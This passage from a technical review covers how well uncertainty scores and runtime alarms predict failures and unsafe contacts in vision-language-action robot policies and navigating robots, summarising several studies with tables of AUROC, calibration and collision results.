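The new policies may account for part of the difference, but the main reason is probably that many failures now had a cause that was visible at the start. Suppose half of the attempts use normal scenes and succeed 79% of the time, while the other half use a black wrist image and all fail. A score that rated every black-image attempt as riskier than every normal one, but was otherwise random, would have an AUROC of 0.91. If the alteration were harmless instead, a score that detected it equally well would have an AUROC of 0.5.

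The result therefore depends on which alterations the test includes. The figures of 0.75 to 0.79 apply to a mixture that researchers assembled, which included several severe alterations. Predictions for a robot that mostly meets small variations in familiar scenes may be closer in quality to those on the standard scenes. Predictions may be better for a robot that works with failing cameras and unusual instructions.

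Handing over to a supervisor also worked better on this mixture, where the decoder head scored 0.46 on the scale from random choice to hindsight. But this supervisor had been trained on the same kinds of alteration. When the camera moved, both policies got worse by about the same amount, so handing over helped little. When something hid most of the target, the supervisor did 9 points worse than the policy it replaced.

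Other researchers have started to treat unfamiliarity as only one part of predicting failure. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses separate predictors for altered inputs and for failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines an unfamiliarity score with a second detector that catches different failures.

### Reading confidence as a chance of success

A policy such as OpenVLA assigns probabilities to its action options. It is an empirical question whether an engineer can treat these probabilities as the chance that the whole task will succeed.

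Zollo and Zemel tested it with four VLAs on four sets of LIBERO tasks, and with two compressed versions of one of them, OpenVLA, on three of the sets. They ran each of the 22 combinations 500 times in simulation. They measured confidence before the robot moved, as the average probability of the options the policy chose for its first action.

The calibration error ranged from 4.6 to 38.1 percentage points. It was highest for OpenVLA on the same ten tasks that Keller and colleagues used, where the policy succeeded in only 53% of runs. Policies could also be underconfident. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of runs on one set and had an error of 16.2 points. Almost all of that error must have been underconfidence, because overconfidence can account for at most 2.8 points when only 2.8% of runs fail.

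The researchers tried one remedy called a *prompt ensemble*, in which a language model wrote 20 rewordings of each instruction and they averaged the policy's confidence over them. The robot still followed the original instruction. The table shows the results for six combinations, with calibration errors in percentage points. The last column is p(1 − p), the Brier score of a forecaster who ignores the robot and always predicts the overall success rate p. Lower is better for every measure except the success rate.

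| Policy and task set | Success | Error | Error with rewordings | Brier score | Brier with rewordings | Brier of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 15.1 | 11.6 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 89.4% | 9.9 | 9.2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
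| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 16.2 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 86.0% | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

The rewordings cut OpenVLA's calibration error by about a quarter to two-fifths but made little difference to the other policies. The policy's original confidence had a worse Brier score than the constant forecast in all 22 combinations. With rewordings, it scored better than the constant forecast in three of the 12 combinations that Zollo and Zemel tested, by 0.001 or less.

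This comparison is slightly unfair to the policies. Nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, and a policy that ranks its attempts well can still have a poor Brier score if its confidence is too high throughout. Zollo and Zemel avoided both problems by replacing every confidence with the policy's own average for that set of tasks. The Brier score generally changed little, so the differences in confidence between runs contained little information about which runs would fail, much like the uncertainty scores within a task.

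Their other remedy was to rescale the confidence for each component of an action separately, because they found that the calibration error for one component, such as a wrist rotation, could be twice that for another. They fitted a Platt curve to each component, using a random fifth of the runs, and averaged the results. On the remaining runs, this consistently gave a lower error than a single curve for the overall confidence, by almost 20% in some cases. The method requires about 100 completed runs on the same tasks, including some failures, and the curves may not suit unfamiliar tasks.

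Confidence also became more informative after the robot started moving. In OpenVLA's runs, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs tended to be widest. It then levelled off or got worse, because a policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even when the task can no longer be completed. The researchers measured progress against the final length of each run, which isn't available while a robot is still working.

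Two runs in which the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack show the problem with deciding too early. Both began with confidence below a threshold set at the lowest 10% of runs. In one, confidence rose, then fell sharply before the robot reached the bottle and knocked it over. In the other, confidence rose above the threshold and stayed there, and the robot succeeded. A rule that relied on the first reading would have stopped both runs, including the successful one.

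### Successes that look like failures

All these comparisons count each task as either a success or a failure, which hides a lot of variation in how well the robot performed it. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had engineers grade 908 successful runs by three VLAs on four simulated tasks. The engineers rated a direct, steady grasp as high quality and repeated drops as low. One policy, π₀, picked up the object in 161 of 500 scenes, but they rated 84 of those successes as low quality.

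They then compared the grades with eight uncertainty scores. Four used the probabilities of the policy's action options, three measured how jerky its commands were, and one measured how much the commands varied when the network processed the same input several times. They averaged most of the scores over the whole run, so the results describe how uncertainty correlates with performance but do not test whether it can predict performance before the robot moves.

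In tests of picking up an object, the entropy of the SpatialVLA policy's action options separated failures from high-quality successes with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was 0.73 for medium-quality successes and 0.48 for low-quality ones, which is no better than chance. An attempt that succeeds after several drops can evidently look as uncertain as one that fails. Stopping such an attempt because of uncertainty would count as a false alarm, even if a person watching would have welcomed the stop.

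When π₀ had to place one object on another, a score of the same kind, based on the probability of its top option, had an AUROC of 0.20 for distinguishing failures from high-quality successes. This means the policy was usually more confident when it failed. Entropy, calculated from the same probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.59. When OpenVLA had to pick up an object, none of the scores reliably separated failures from even the best successes.

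Some failures received low uncertainty scores because the robot had not moved, so its commands were not jerky. Valle and colleagues suggest that the policy may not have found the object in these cases. Running the network several times on the same input and measuring how much its actions varied was no more reliable. In half of the combinations of policy and task, the actions were identical every time, so the score was useless. The researchers recommend checking each score on the specific policy and task before relying on it.

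### Whether a robot could act on the score

A score can predict failure better than chance and still be too weak to change what a robot should do. Suppose half of a policy's attempts at a task fail, roughly the rate Keller and colleagues measured after ten rounds. An engineer sets the threshold so that the robot stops 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the results are as follows.

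| AUROC | Failures caught | Chance of failure after an alarm | Chance of failure without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 19% | 65% | 47% |
| 0.79 | 44% | 82% | 38% |

With an AUROC of 0.61, the alarm changes the decision only if the limit h/D, how bad a pause is divided by how bad a failure is, lies between 47% and 65%. If a failure is ten times as bad as a pause, the limit is 10%, and the robot should always pause, whether or not the alarm sounds. If a failure is only slightly worse than a pause, the robot should always try. With an AUROC of 0.79, the alarm matters over a wider range, but it still can't make any attempt safe enough when failures are much worse than pauses.

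It is reasonable to assume that uncertainty tracks task failure closely enough to act on when a robot has to recognise a job it has never practised. In the experiment by Keller and colleagues, declining the seven tasks without demonstrations would have avoided a great many failures and given up almost no successes. The assumption has weaker support when a practised task has visibly changed, and very little when the robot has to choose between ordinary starting setups for that task. An arm that had only ever folded laundry could reasonably use its uncertainty score to decline Jenga, but an arm trained on Jenga shouldn't rely on the score to choose between two upright towers.

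All of these correlations come from simulation. None of the four groups measured how well a score taken before movement predicts success on a physical robot. The correlations on hardware could be higher or lower. Sensor faults, delays and worn parts would make outcomes more random and so harder to predict, but real rooms also vary more than the standard starting scenes, which could make some failures easier to predict.

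The closest evidence from a real arm comes from Römer and colleagues, who used velocity-field disagreement on starting scenes to decide which demonstrations to collect for three tasks. After 150 demonstrations, the arm's average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the next best method. This suggests that the disagreement score can find gaps in a real robot's training, but the comparison doesn't measure how often an uncertain attempt fails.

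Another 152 runs on the arm, recorded to test alarms during movement, had unfamiliar objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan. The arm succeeded in 85 of them. A robot programmed not to start when it detected an unfamiliar object would have avoided 67 failures but lost 85 successes.

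## Alarms raised while the robot is acting

A robot that starts a task despite being unsure of success can keep checking for trouble as it works. Each new camera image produces another uncertainty score, so a monitor can react when a block twists halfway out of a tower, even if the first image showed no sign of the problem. But the monitor has to decide at every step using only the scores so far, and one stray score above the threshold can interrupt a run that was going well.

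Scores also vary during a normal run, and may be low while an arm crosses empty space and high while it grips a block. A fixed threshold has to be above the highest normal score, so it is too lenient when normal scores are low. A threshold that varies over time can be tight throughout, but its value at step 80 is based on step 80 of earlier runs, so a run that is merely slow may set off the alarm.

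An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. Suppose a tower starts to tip 12 seconds into a run and hits the table a second later. Alarms at 12.2 and 13.1 seconds both count as correct under ordinary accuracy, but only the first gives the arm a chance to do anything. In their 2025 paper on failure prediction, Römer and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called *timestep-wise accuracy*:

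½ × (share of successful runs without an alarm + average of (1 − t) over failed runs)

Here t is the fraction of the time limit that has passed when the alarm sounds, and a missed failure contributes 0. A detector that flags every run immediately scores 0.5, as does one that waits until the last step and then classifies every run correctly.

### Learning from successes alone

FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu and colleagues tested on towels and spills, learns only from successful runs. They compared several scores, and the most consistent was one they call logpZO. It uses a flow-matching network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise. For a new observation o, the network f makes a single step:

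z = o + f(o, 0), score = ‖z‖²

If the observation is familiar, z resembles ordinary noise. If it is unfamiliar, z tends to land further from zero, which raises the score. The score doesn't depend on the action the policy chose.

The threshold at time t is μ(t) + h × s(t). The average score μ(t) and the scale s(t) come from one group of successful runs. The multiplier h comes from a second group and is set so that about 95% of successful runs should stay below the threshold throughout. On the spill task, the second group had only 12 to 18 runs, but a 5% limit on false alarms needs at least 19.

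In simulation, robots had to put a square nut on a rod, move a can to a bin, assemble a frame, and pass a hammer from one arm to another. Partway through some runs, the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres to imitate a bump. This cut one policy's success rate from 85% to 63% on the hammer task and from 77% to 53% on the frame task. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use the best score in each setting, which an engineer would not know in advance.

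With the best scores, the alarm came, on average, before a successful run would have finished. That is a weak test of lead time, because a robot can drop something long before then. In the examples that Xu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm sounded when the nut slipped from the gripper, when a fold failed, and when both arms dropped the hammer, which is too late to protect anything underneath it.

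An older method, STAC, was much slower to raise alarms. At each step it samples 256 action sequences and measures how much they disagree with the previous step's, adding up the disagreement over the run. On the nut task its alarms came at step 352 on average, although a successful run took about 151 steps. A threshold that varied over time brought the average down to step 119 and improved accuracy on that task, but reduced accuracy on the can task.

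Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score could miss a tower that has started to lean while the gripper is working normally.

### Waiting for two warnings

FIPER, the system in the 2025 paper by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. The first uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar the observations are. The second, action-chunk entropy, measures how widely the policy's sampled actions scatter. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single strange image has little effect.

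The score has to be added up over a short window for the alarm to come early. Failed runs usually continue until the time limit, so a score added up since the start ends up high just because the run was long. Römer and colleagues found that such totals mostly detect failures by the length of the run, and therefore late.

Tests of FIPER covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). Some runs had blocks of a different size, a twisted rope or a chair in a new position. FIPER learned from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO, and ranged from 66% for sorting to 96% for the chair. Its timestep-wise accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for logpZO. The average alarm came 30% of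 the way to the time limit.

These averages depend heavily on how the two warnings are combined and how the thresholds are set:

| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | One fixed value | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Separate value for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
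| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score is high | One fixed value | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Separate value for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The headline results come from the version in the third row, which interrupts about one successful run in three. That version sets a separate threshold for each step, so the chances of a false alarm add up over the run and the proven limit on false alarms does not apply. The limit does apply to the version in the first row, which misses 28% of failures and raises alarms later. Römer and colleagues also chose the window lengths and threshold types using results from the same five tasks, so all of these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

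The best row depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with an unneeded stop. If one run in five fails, moving from the third row to the fourth adds about 38 unneeded stops per 100 runs and prevents 1.4 missed failures. Leaving aside the benefit of earlier alarms, this is worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least 27 times as bad as an unneeded stop. Römer and colleagues suggest letting either score alone trigger an alarm when failures could endanger people or damage expensive objects. The VLA-FAIL system of Seligmann and colleagues also raises an alarm when either of its scores is high. One score measures how unusual the policy's internal features are, and the other measures how well successive action sequences agree where they overlap.

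### When the scene is new but the robot can cope

In their 2026 paper on velocity-field disagreement, Römer and colleagues argue that a shift in the observations is not by itself a reliable sign of failure for modern generalist policies, because these policies can handle some new scenes.

The researchers compared detectors on a real arm with new objects, such as fruit or a pan, in front of it, on a simulated pushing task, and on household tasks with seven kinds of change, such as new camera positions. Velocity-field disagreement reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, 8 percentage points above logpZO, the best of the earlier methods. On the real arm it reached 73%, with thresholds set from 10 successful runs per task.

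The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Velocity-field disagreement flagged 19% of successful runs, while logpZO flagged 42% and random network distillation flagged 46%. The balanced accuracies imply that velocity-field disagreement caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. Velocity-field disagreement is therefore better for a robot that has to finish tasks in changing rooms, but an engineer who cares mainly about missed failures might prefer logpZO. The alarms from velocity-field disagreement were only slightly more timely, with a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.60 compared with 0.58 for one of the older methods.

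### Learning from recorded failures

A detector trained on examples of failure can learn to recognize them, instead of treating everything unusual as a failure. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on the internal features of VLAs, using runs labelled only as successes or failures, without marking when they went wrong. In a plot of one VLA's features, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that a detector trained on some tasks might work on others.

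The SAFE detector was tested with three VLAs on ten long household tasks in simulation, seven used for training and three held out. It was also tested in a second simulator and on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of the arm's 13 tasks. Averaged over the simulations, the better version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.78 on the held-out tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Scores based on the probabilities the policy assigned to its action options did little better than chance. SAFE was also the best detector on the real arm, and it added less than a millisecond per decision. In *Progress Probes P²* (2026), monitors that, like SAFE, read a VLA's internal features were again the strongest overall.

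The AUROC of 0.78 is based on the highest score in each run, including scores from after the robot had failed. To check the timing of the alarms, Gu and colleagues marked when a person would have said that each run had failed. The alarm could come before that point on average, but it did not in every run. In their examples from the real arm, the alarm sounded after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

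SAFE did much worse in some later tests. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, compared it with FAIL-Detect and their own system, which an earlier version of the paper called ReconVLA. Their monitor measures how far the policy's internal state is from the states in successful runs, and they combined it with a second score that predicts how far an action will depart from an expert's. They also shortened the runs task by task, which should make it harder for a detector to benefit from the extra length of failed runs. The AUROCs on held-out tasks were:

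| Detector | Object tasks | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler network | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SentryVLA, both scores | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

All four detectors did well when the task was to pick up a particular object, but none did much better than chance when the robot had to tell similar objects apart by their position. The same policy controlled the robot throughout, so a detector that works on one group of tasks may be nearly useless on another.

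### Alarms before the mistake

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements of lead time in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They used a vision-language model to mark the moment in videos of failed runs when the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. They counted an alarm only if it came at or before that moment.

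They also built their own detector, VLA-TuG. SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps after a dropped object has hit the table. VLA-TuG trains only on the steps before the mistake, so it learns what precedes a failure. The table gives the share of failures each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the first step would score 20%.

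| Test | SAFE, practised tasks | SAFE, new tasks | VLA-TuG, practised tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, π₀.₅ policy | 75.5% | 34.9% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| Long tasks, GR00T policy | 74.1% | 51.2% | 70.5% | 47.4% |
| New kinds of skill | 62.5% | 30.1% | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real arm | 44.5% | 25.1% | 47.6% | 25.8% |

For new tasks, training on the steps before the mistake helped in two of the three simulated tests. On the real arm, both detectors were only slightly better than random flagging on new tasks. The exact figures are uncertain because the real tests covered eight tasks and the failure times came from a model rather than from people, but the drop from practised to new tasks is consistent enough to take seriously.

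Because Podolinsky and colleagues had recorded failures, they could also set a threshold that limits both false alarms and failures caught too late. When no threshold could meet both limits, the method returned none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests. When it returned one, both limits always held on practised tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of tests, depending on the target. An ordinary conformal threshold, which limits only false alarms, met its target in at most 21% of tests.

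### Short spikes in long runs

Averaging uncertainty over a whole run can hide a brief spike when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot's entropy is 1 bit for 380 steps and 3 bits for the 20 steps in which it fumbles a grasp. The average is 1.1 bits, lower than in a successful run that stays at 1.2. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in OpenVLA's runs. On the long household tasks, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 for detecting failures, no better than chance.

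Replacing the average entropy over a run with the highest average over any 70 consecutive steps raised the AUROC to 0.70. Part of this gain may come from run length, since a longer run has more chances to produce a high value. The single highest entropy in a run worked worse than the plain average, because successful runs have harmless spikes too. Seventy steps last about three and a half seconds, so a live alarm based on this window could easily come after a tower has fallen.

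They then gave more weight to uncertainty when the robot's commands were reversing direction, reasoning that a shaking arm is about to fail. In one version, entropy during a reversal counted nine times as much as entropy during steady motion. With a 60-step window, this raised the AUROC to 0.74. Tuning the window and the weights, including one for each component of the movement, raised it to 0.84. But for two of the four groups of tasks, the tuned weights counted entropy during steady motion 19 times as much as entropy during a reversal, so a shaking arm is not a general sign of failure.

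### Confident, smooth and wrong

Suppose an arm faces an upright tower and pulls out the one block that holds it up. The image resembles hundreds in the training data, so a novelty score stays low. The policy's sampled actions all agree, so their entropy is low. A second policy trained on the same data would probably make the same pull, so disagreement would be low too. The motion is steady until the tower falls. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss this kind of failure, which happens close to the states in the demonstrations.

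He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, and it replayed a memorised movement when shown a cat. Its observations were unfamiliar, but its actions probably scattered very little, so FIPER, which requires both scores to be high, could easily have missed the failure. A rule that requires only one high score could have caught it, but would raise many more false alarms elsewhere.

A detector trained only on successful runs can learn what normal looks like, but not which departures from normal matter or which normal-looking actions lead to failure. It can learn both if its training data also includes recorded failures. If the arm has often brought down towers by pulling a supporting block, and the policy's features still encode which block that is, a detector could learn to flag the pull before it starts. It may still miss kinds of failure that nobody has recorded, and recording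 them requires letting the robot fail. If no camera can show how tight a block is until it starts to move, neither kind of detector can respond to the tightness before then.

Some newer systems combine the two kinds of data. *VLAConf* (2026) learns a familiarity score from successful demonstrations, then uses labelled outcomes to turn it into a probability of success. *ReAP* (2026) learns from images what failure looks like, then predicts whether a proposed action will lead to failure before the robot carries it out. This could in principle catch a mistake made with high confidence, if the system correctly predicts what the action will do.

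### What happens after the alarm

Most of these studies measure whether alarms were correct, but not whether they improved the robot's performance. Xu and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and both papers by Römer and colleagues compare alarms with the outcomes of runs, but report no success or accident rates for a robot that responds to them. Podolinsky and colleagues describe one example in which their detector paused a robot that was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer, and the robot succeeded after a nudge to the left. They present this as a demonstration and did not measure how often such corrections work.

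Lyu and colleagues tested their monitor on a real arm working near the edge of its workspace. Without the monitor, the arm's built-in protection halted it in all 20 trials. With the monitor, this happened in 4 of 20 trials, because the monitor paused the arm first in the other 16. The arm did not finish its task in those 16 trials. Because every trial without the monitor ended in a protective stop, the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

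Their system also used uncertainty to choose actions rather than to stop. On the simulated object tasks, it sampled ten action sequences at each step and carried out the one it predicted would differ least from an expert's. The success rate rose from 56% to 73%, while choosing among the ten at random gave 57%.

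## From failed tasks to physical harm

Tests of failure alarms usually count every failure the same, so an alarm can score well by catching most failed runs and still prevent very little harm. Suppose a laundry robot fails 100 times, dropping a cloth 99 times and crushing someone's hand once. If a dropped cloth counts as 1 unit of harm and a crushed hand as 10,000, an alarm that catches every dropped cloth but misses the crushed hand has caught 99% of the failures but less than 1% of the harm.

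A robot can also do damage while succeeding at its task. *CARE* (2025), a paper on visual navigation, reports an arrival rate that includes runs where the robot hit something on the way. It lists collisions separately, but many robotics papers report only success rates.

### Damage during successful tasks

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured the unsafe behaviour that task success rates miss. They ran 24 VLAs on unmodified simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks and checked each run against a list of safety limits. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, an object that wasn't part of the task moved more than 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilted by more than 15 degrees. They dropped a limit for any task that required breaking it, such as the tilt limit when the robot puts a bottle in a wine rack.

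Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their tabletop runs, but 18% to 28% of each policy's runs were unsafe. The safest of them succeeded in 97.6% of runs and broke a limit in 18%, so at least 15.6% of its runs were both successful and unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke a limit. The most successful policies were not always the safest. One succeeded almost 25 percentage points more often than OpenVLA but stayed within the limits in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA.

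A yes-or-no verdict treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore also scored how far each run went past its limits:

severity = min { 1, (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit) }

When the severe value for contact force is 400 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. The severe value for moving a nearby object is 10 millimetres, so nudging a salt shaker by that much also scores 1. The researchers acknowledge that equal scores for different limits do not mean equal harm. Their scenes contain no people, so the benchmark can't measure the risk to a person's hand.

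The benchmark compares policies but does not test whether a policy's uncertainty rises before the robot hits something too hard. Most work comparing uncertainty with physical events concerns robots that drive, fly or walk, whose collisions and falls are easy to record.

### Slowing down in unfamiliar places

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) built an early robot that steered with a neural network in places that resembled its training data and switched to a slower, safe controller elsewhere. It detected unfamiliar places with an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress images and then rebuild them. An autoencoder usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the robot is somewhere new.

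In familiar kinds of places, the robot drove 50% faster than the safe controller alone. In new ones it drove cautiously while collecting data for further training. *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter's doctoral thesis from the same year, also describes a planner that learned the probability of colliding with something beyond the robot's view. The planner avoided collisions at up to twice the speed of conventional planners, and returned to ordinary safety rules in situations unlike those in its training data.

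Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, replaced the switch between two controllers with a gradual reduction in speed. Their robots had to crash in order to learn what a crash looks like, so the aim was to make the early crashes gentle. An ensemble of networks, with dropout left on, predicted whether a sequence of commands would end in a collision. The planner then used

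cautious probability = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

collision cost = cautious probability × c × speed²

Here f is the networks' raw output, L(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−y)) converts it to a probability, λ sets the degree of caution, and c sets the weight of a collision. Suppose f has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2. The probability is then 4.7% with λ = 0 and 27% with λ = 1. To keep the collision cost the same, the robot would have to slow to about 42% of its former speed.

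The penalty for a crash grows with the square of the robot's speed, so it roughly measures harm as well as failure. A crash at twice the speed is penalized four times as much, which is about right for the energy of the impact, but the penalty doesn't account for what the robot hits.

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a small drone and a model car. The cautious car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second during training than one that ignored uncertainty, and it drove about as well afterwards. This comparison used only two complete training runs per setting, so the figure is imprecise. The cautious drone had substantially fewer crashes, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach the target speed. A pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and each takeover counted as a crash.

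A robot might crash less just because it moves more slowly. To check this, the researchers replaced the uncertainty term in a simulated drone's controller with a constant. Small constants made the drone slower without making it safer, and a large one made it safer but much worse at its task. Varying the caution with the estimated uncertainty gave a better compromise between safety and performance, which is good evidence that the estimate contained information about where the danger was. The researchers also warn that a robot whose estimates are too pessimistic will be "perpetually scared" and never perform well.

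### Unfamiliar images and actual crashes

In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether unfamiliar images are a useful warning of crashes. They trained models on a miniature car's recordings from one building and tested the models on 29,138 short movements recorded in another.

Each method could prompt a person to take over, and the researchers assumed that a takeover always prevents the crash. They set each method's threshold so that the car drove itself for a given share of the time. The table shows the percentage of crashes each method would have prevented.

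| Basis for asking for help | Car drives itself 50% of the time | Car drives itself 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the image | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Ensemble of collision predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble applied to images redrawn to look familiar | 91.4% | 64.0% |

The unfamiliarity score did worse than chance, since asking for help at random half the time should avert roughly half the crashes. Most of the benefit came from predicting collisions directly. Adding an uncertainty estimate to that prediction made the most difference when the car could seldom ask for help, raising the share of crashes averted from 50.7% to 65.2%.

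The test is somewhat unfair to Richter and Roy's approach, in which the robot only has to recognise that a building is new and then drive slowly throughout. Here, the score was used to find the dangerous moments within a new building, where many images are unfamiliar for harmless reasons. But the score was also poor at telling the two buildings apart, since its values for them overlapped considerably.

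Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, studied the question in simulated city driving. They trained an ensemble of models to estimate how likely an expert driver was to follow a given path. The planner chose either the path with the highest average score across the ensemble or the path with the highest minimum score. The tests included hills, roundabouts and unusually angled turns, which were absent from the training town.

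On the unusual turns, the planner reached its destination without an infraction in 74% of runs when it used a single model, 84% when it averaged the ensemble, and 87% when it planned for the worst model. On hills the figures were 70%, 98% and 88%. On roundabouts they were only 20%, 38% and 42%, so even planning for the worst model failed in most runs. Planning for the worst model did better than averaging on turns and roundabouts, but worse on hills.

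Infractions were collisions or breaches of the road rules, and planners that succeeded more often did not always commit fewer of them. On the unusual turns, the averaging planner succeeded more often than the single model but committed about 40% more infractions per kilometre. These rates are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance. Still, ranking the planners by success would have given only weak evidence about which was least likely to hit something.

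Filos and colleagues also recorded 50 crashes for each of two planners and examined the scores four seconds before impact, which is enough time for a car to brake. They found that disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but the single model's estimate of how expert-like its path was could not be used to detect crashes.

### Collisions and falls in later work

Later navigation studies still use collisions as the outcome. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), a simulated robot gave unfamiliar pedestrians more room and avoided them more safely than a robot without an uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) concerns robots that push objects large enough to block their view. Its method predicts a range of possible collision costs. The robot steers away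 when the average is high and looks for a better view when the spread is wide.

*DUGM-R* (2026) uses a rising risk score to start an evasive manoeuvre before a collision, and includes 24 runs per method with a real robot among pedestrians. These runs are realistic but few. Even 24 runs without a collision would support only the claim that the collision rate is below about 12% per run.

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of warning signals. It covers six published systems that follow spoken-style directions, such as going downstairs and stopping by the kitchen table, through simulated homes. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact with a wall or furniture. The simulator normally lets a robot slide along whatever it hits. Turning this off lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so the usual setting had been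 hiding the consequences of the collisions.

The researchers then tested which signals could predict a collision within the next three actions. The entropy of a system's choices had an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.67. The clearance that a depth camera measured ahead of the robot reached 0.76 to 0.83. A record of places where the robot had already got stuck did even better, but it can't predict the first contact at a new spot. When they excluded places where the robot had already got stuck, depth still reached 0.71 to 0.85, while the policies' own scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65.

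A simple guard based on depth and past collisions, with no uncertainty estimate, removed 62% to 98% of the colliding steps when sliding was off. It also raised success rates, mainly because robots stopped pushing against the same obstacle. The comparison did not include an ensemble or another estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which might have done better than entropy. The guard used a simulated depth camera with a view in every direction, and Pham and colleagues have not tested it on a physical robot. They note that they measured whether contact occurred, but not its force or the damage it did.

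For legged robots, the obvious physical failure is a fall. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) examined 1,600 planned movements for a humanoid robot, 282 of which ended in a fall. The trunk's planned lean predicted falls with an AUROC of 0.92, and a score combining several features reached 0.90. But using the combined score to choose among candidate movements raised the share in which the robot stayed upright by only 1.5 percentage points, to 85%.

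The score distinguished risky kinds of movement from safe ones, but it was much less reliable for choosing between candidates for the same instruction. Keller and colleagues found a similar pattern with uncertainty scores, which separated tasks well but did little better than chance within a task. Running each candidate in a physics simulator worked better because it showed whether the robot fell.

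Another approach is to train on falls directly. *SafeFall* (2025) used 81,920 simulated runs to train a fall predictor together with a policy that limits the damage of falling. *Standing Tall* (2025) trained a similar predictor on pushes to the back of a two-legged robot, and reports that the predictor is not expected to work well on pushes from the side.

Studies of walking robots do not always record falls separately. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to ignore its camera and walk by feel when its estimate of the terrain became too uncertain. In simulation with badly corrupted images, it crossed 95% to 100% of the test terrains, depending on their type. A version that had also learned to walk by feel, but had no uncertainty estimate to trigger the switch, crossed 73% to 96%. These scores do not distinguish between a robot that stops short and one that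 falls.

### Deciding when to defer

Even a score that predicts harm needs a threshold. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) examines how much the choice of threshold matters compared with the choice of uncertainty estimator. The system in the study recognises what a person is doing from a short recording. A robot acts on the result if the uncertainty is low enough, and otherwise *defers* (uses a fallback).

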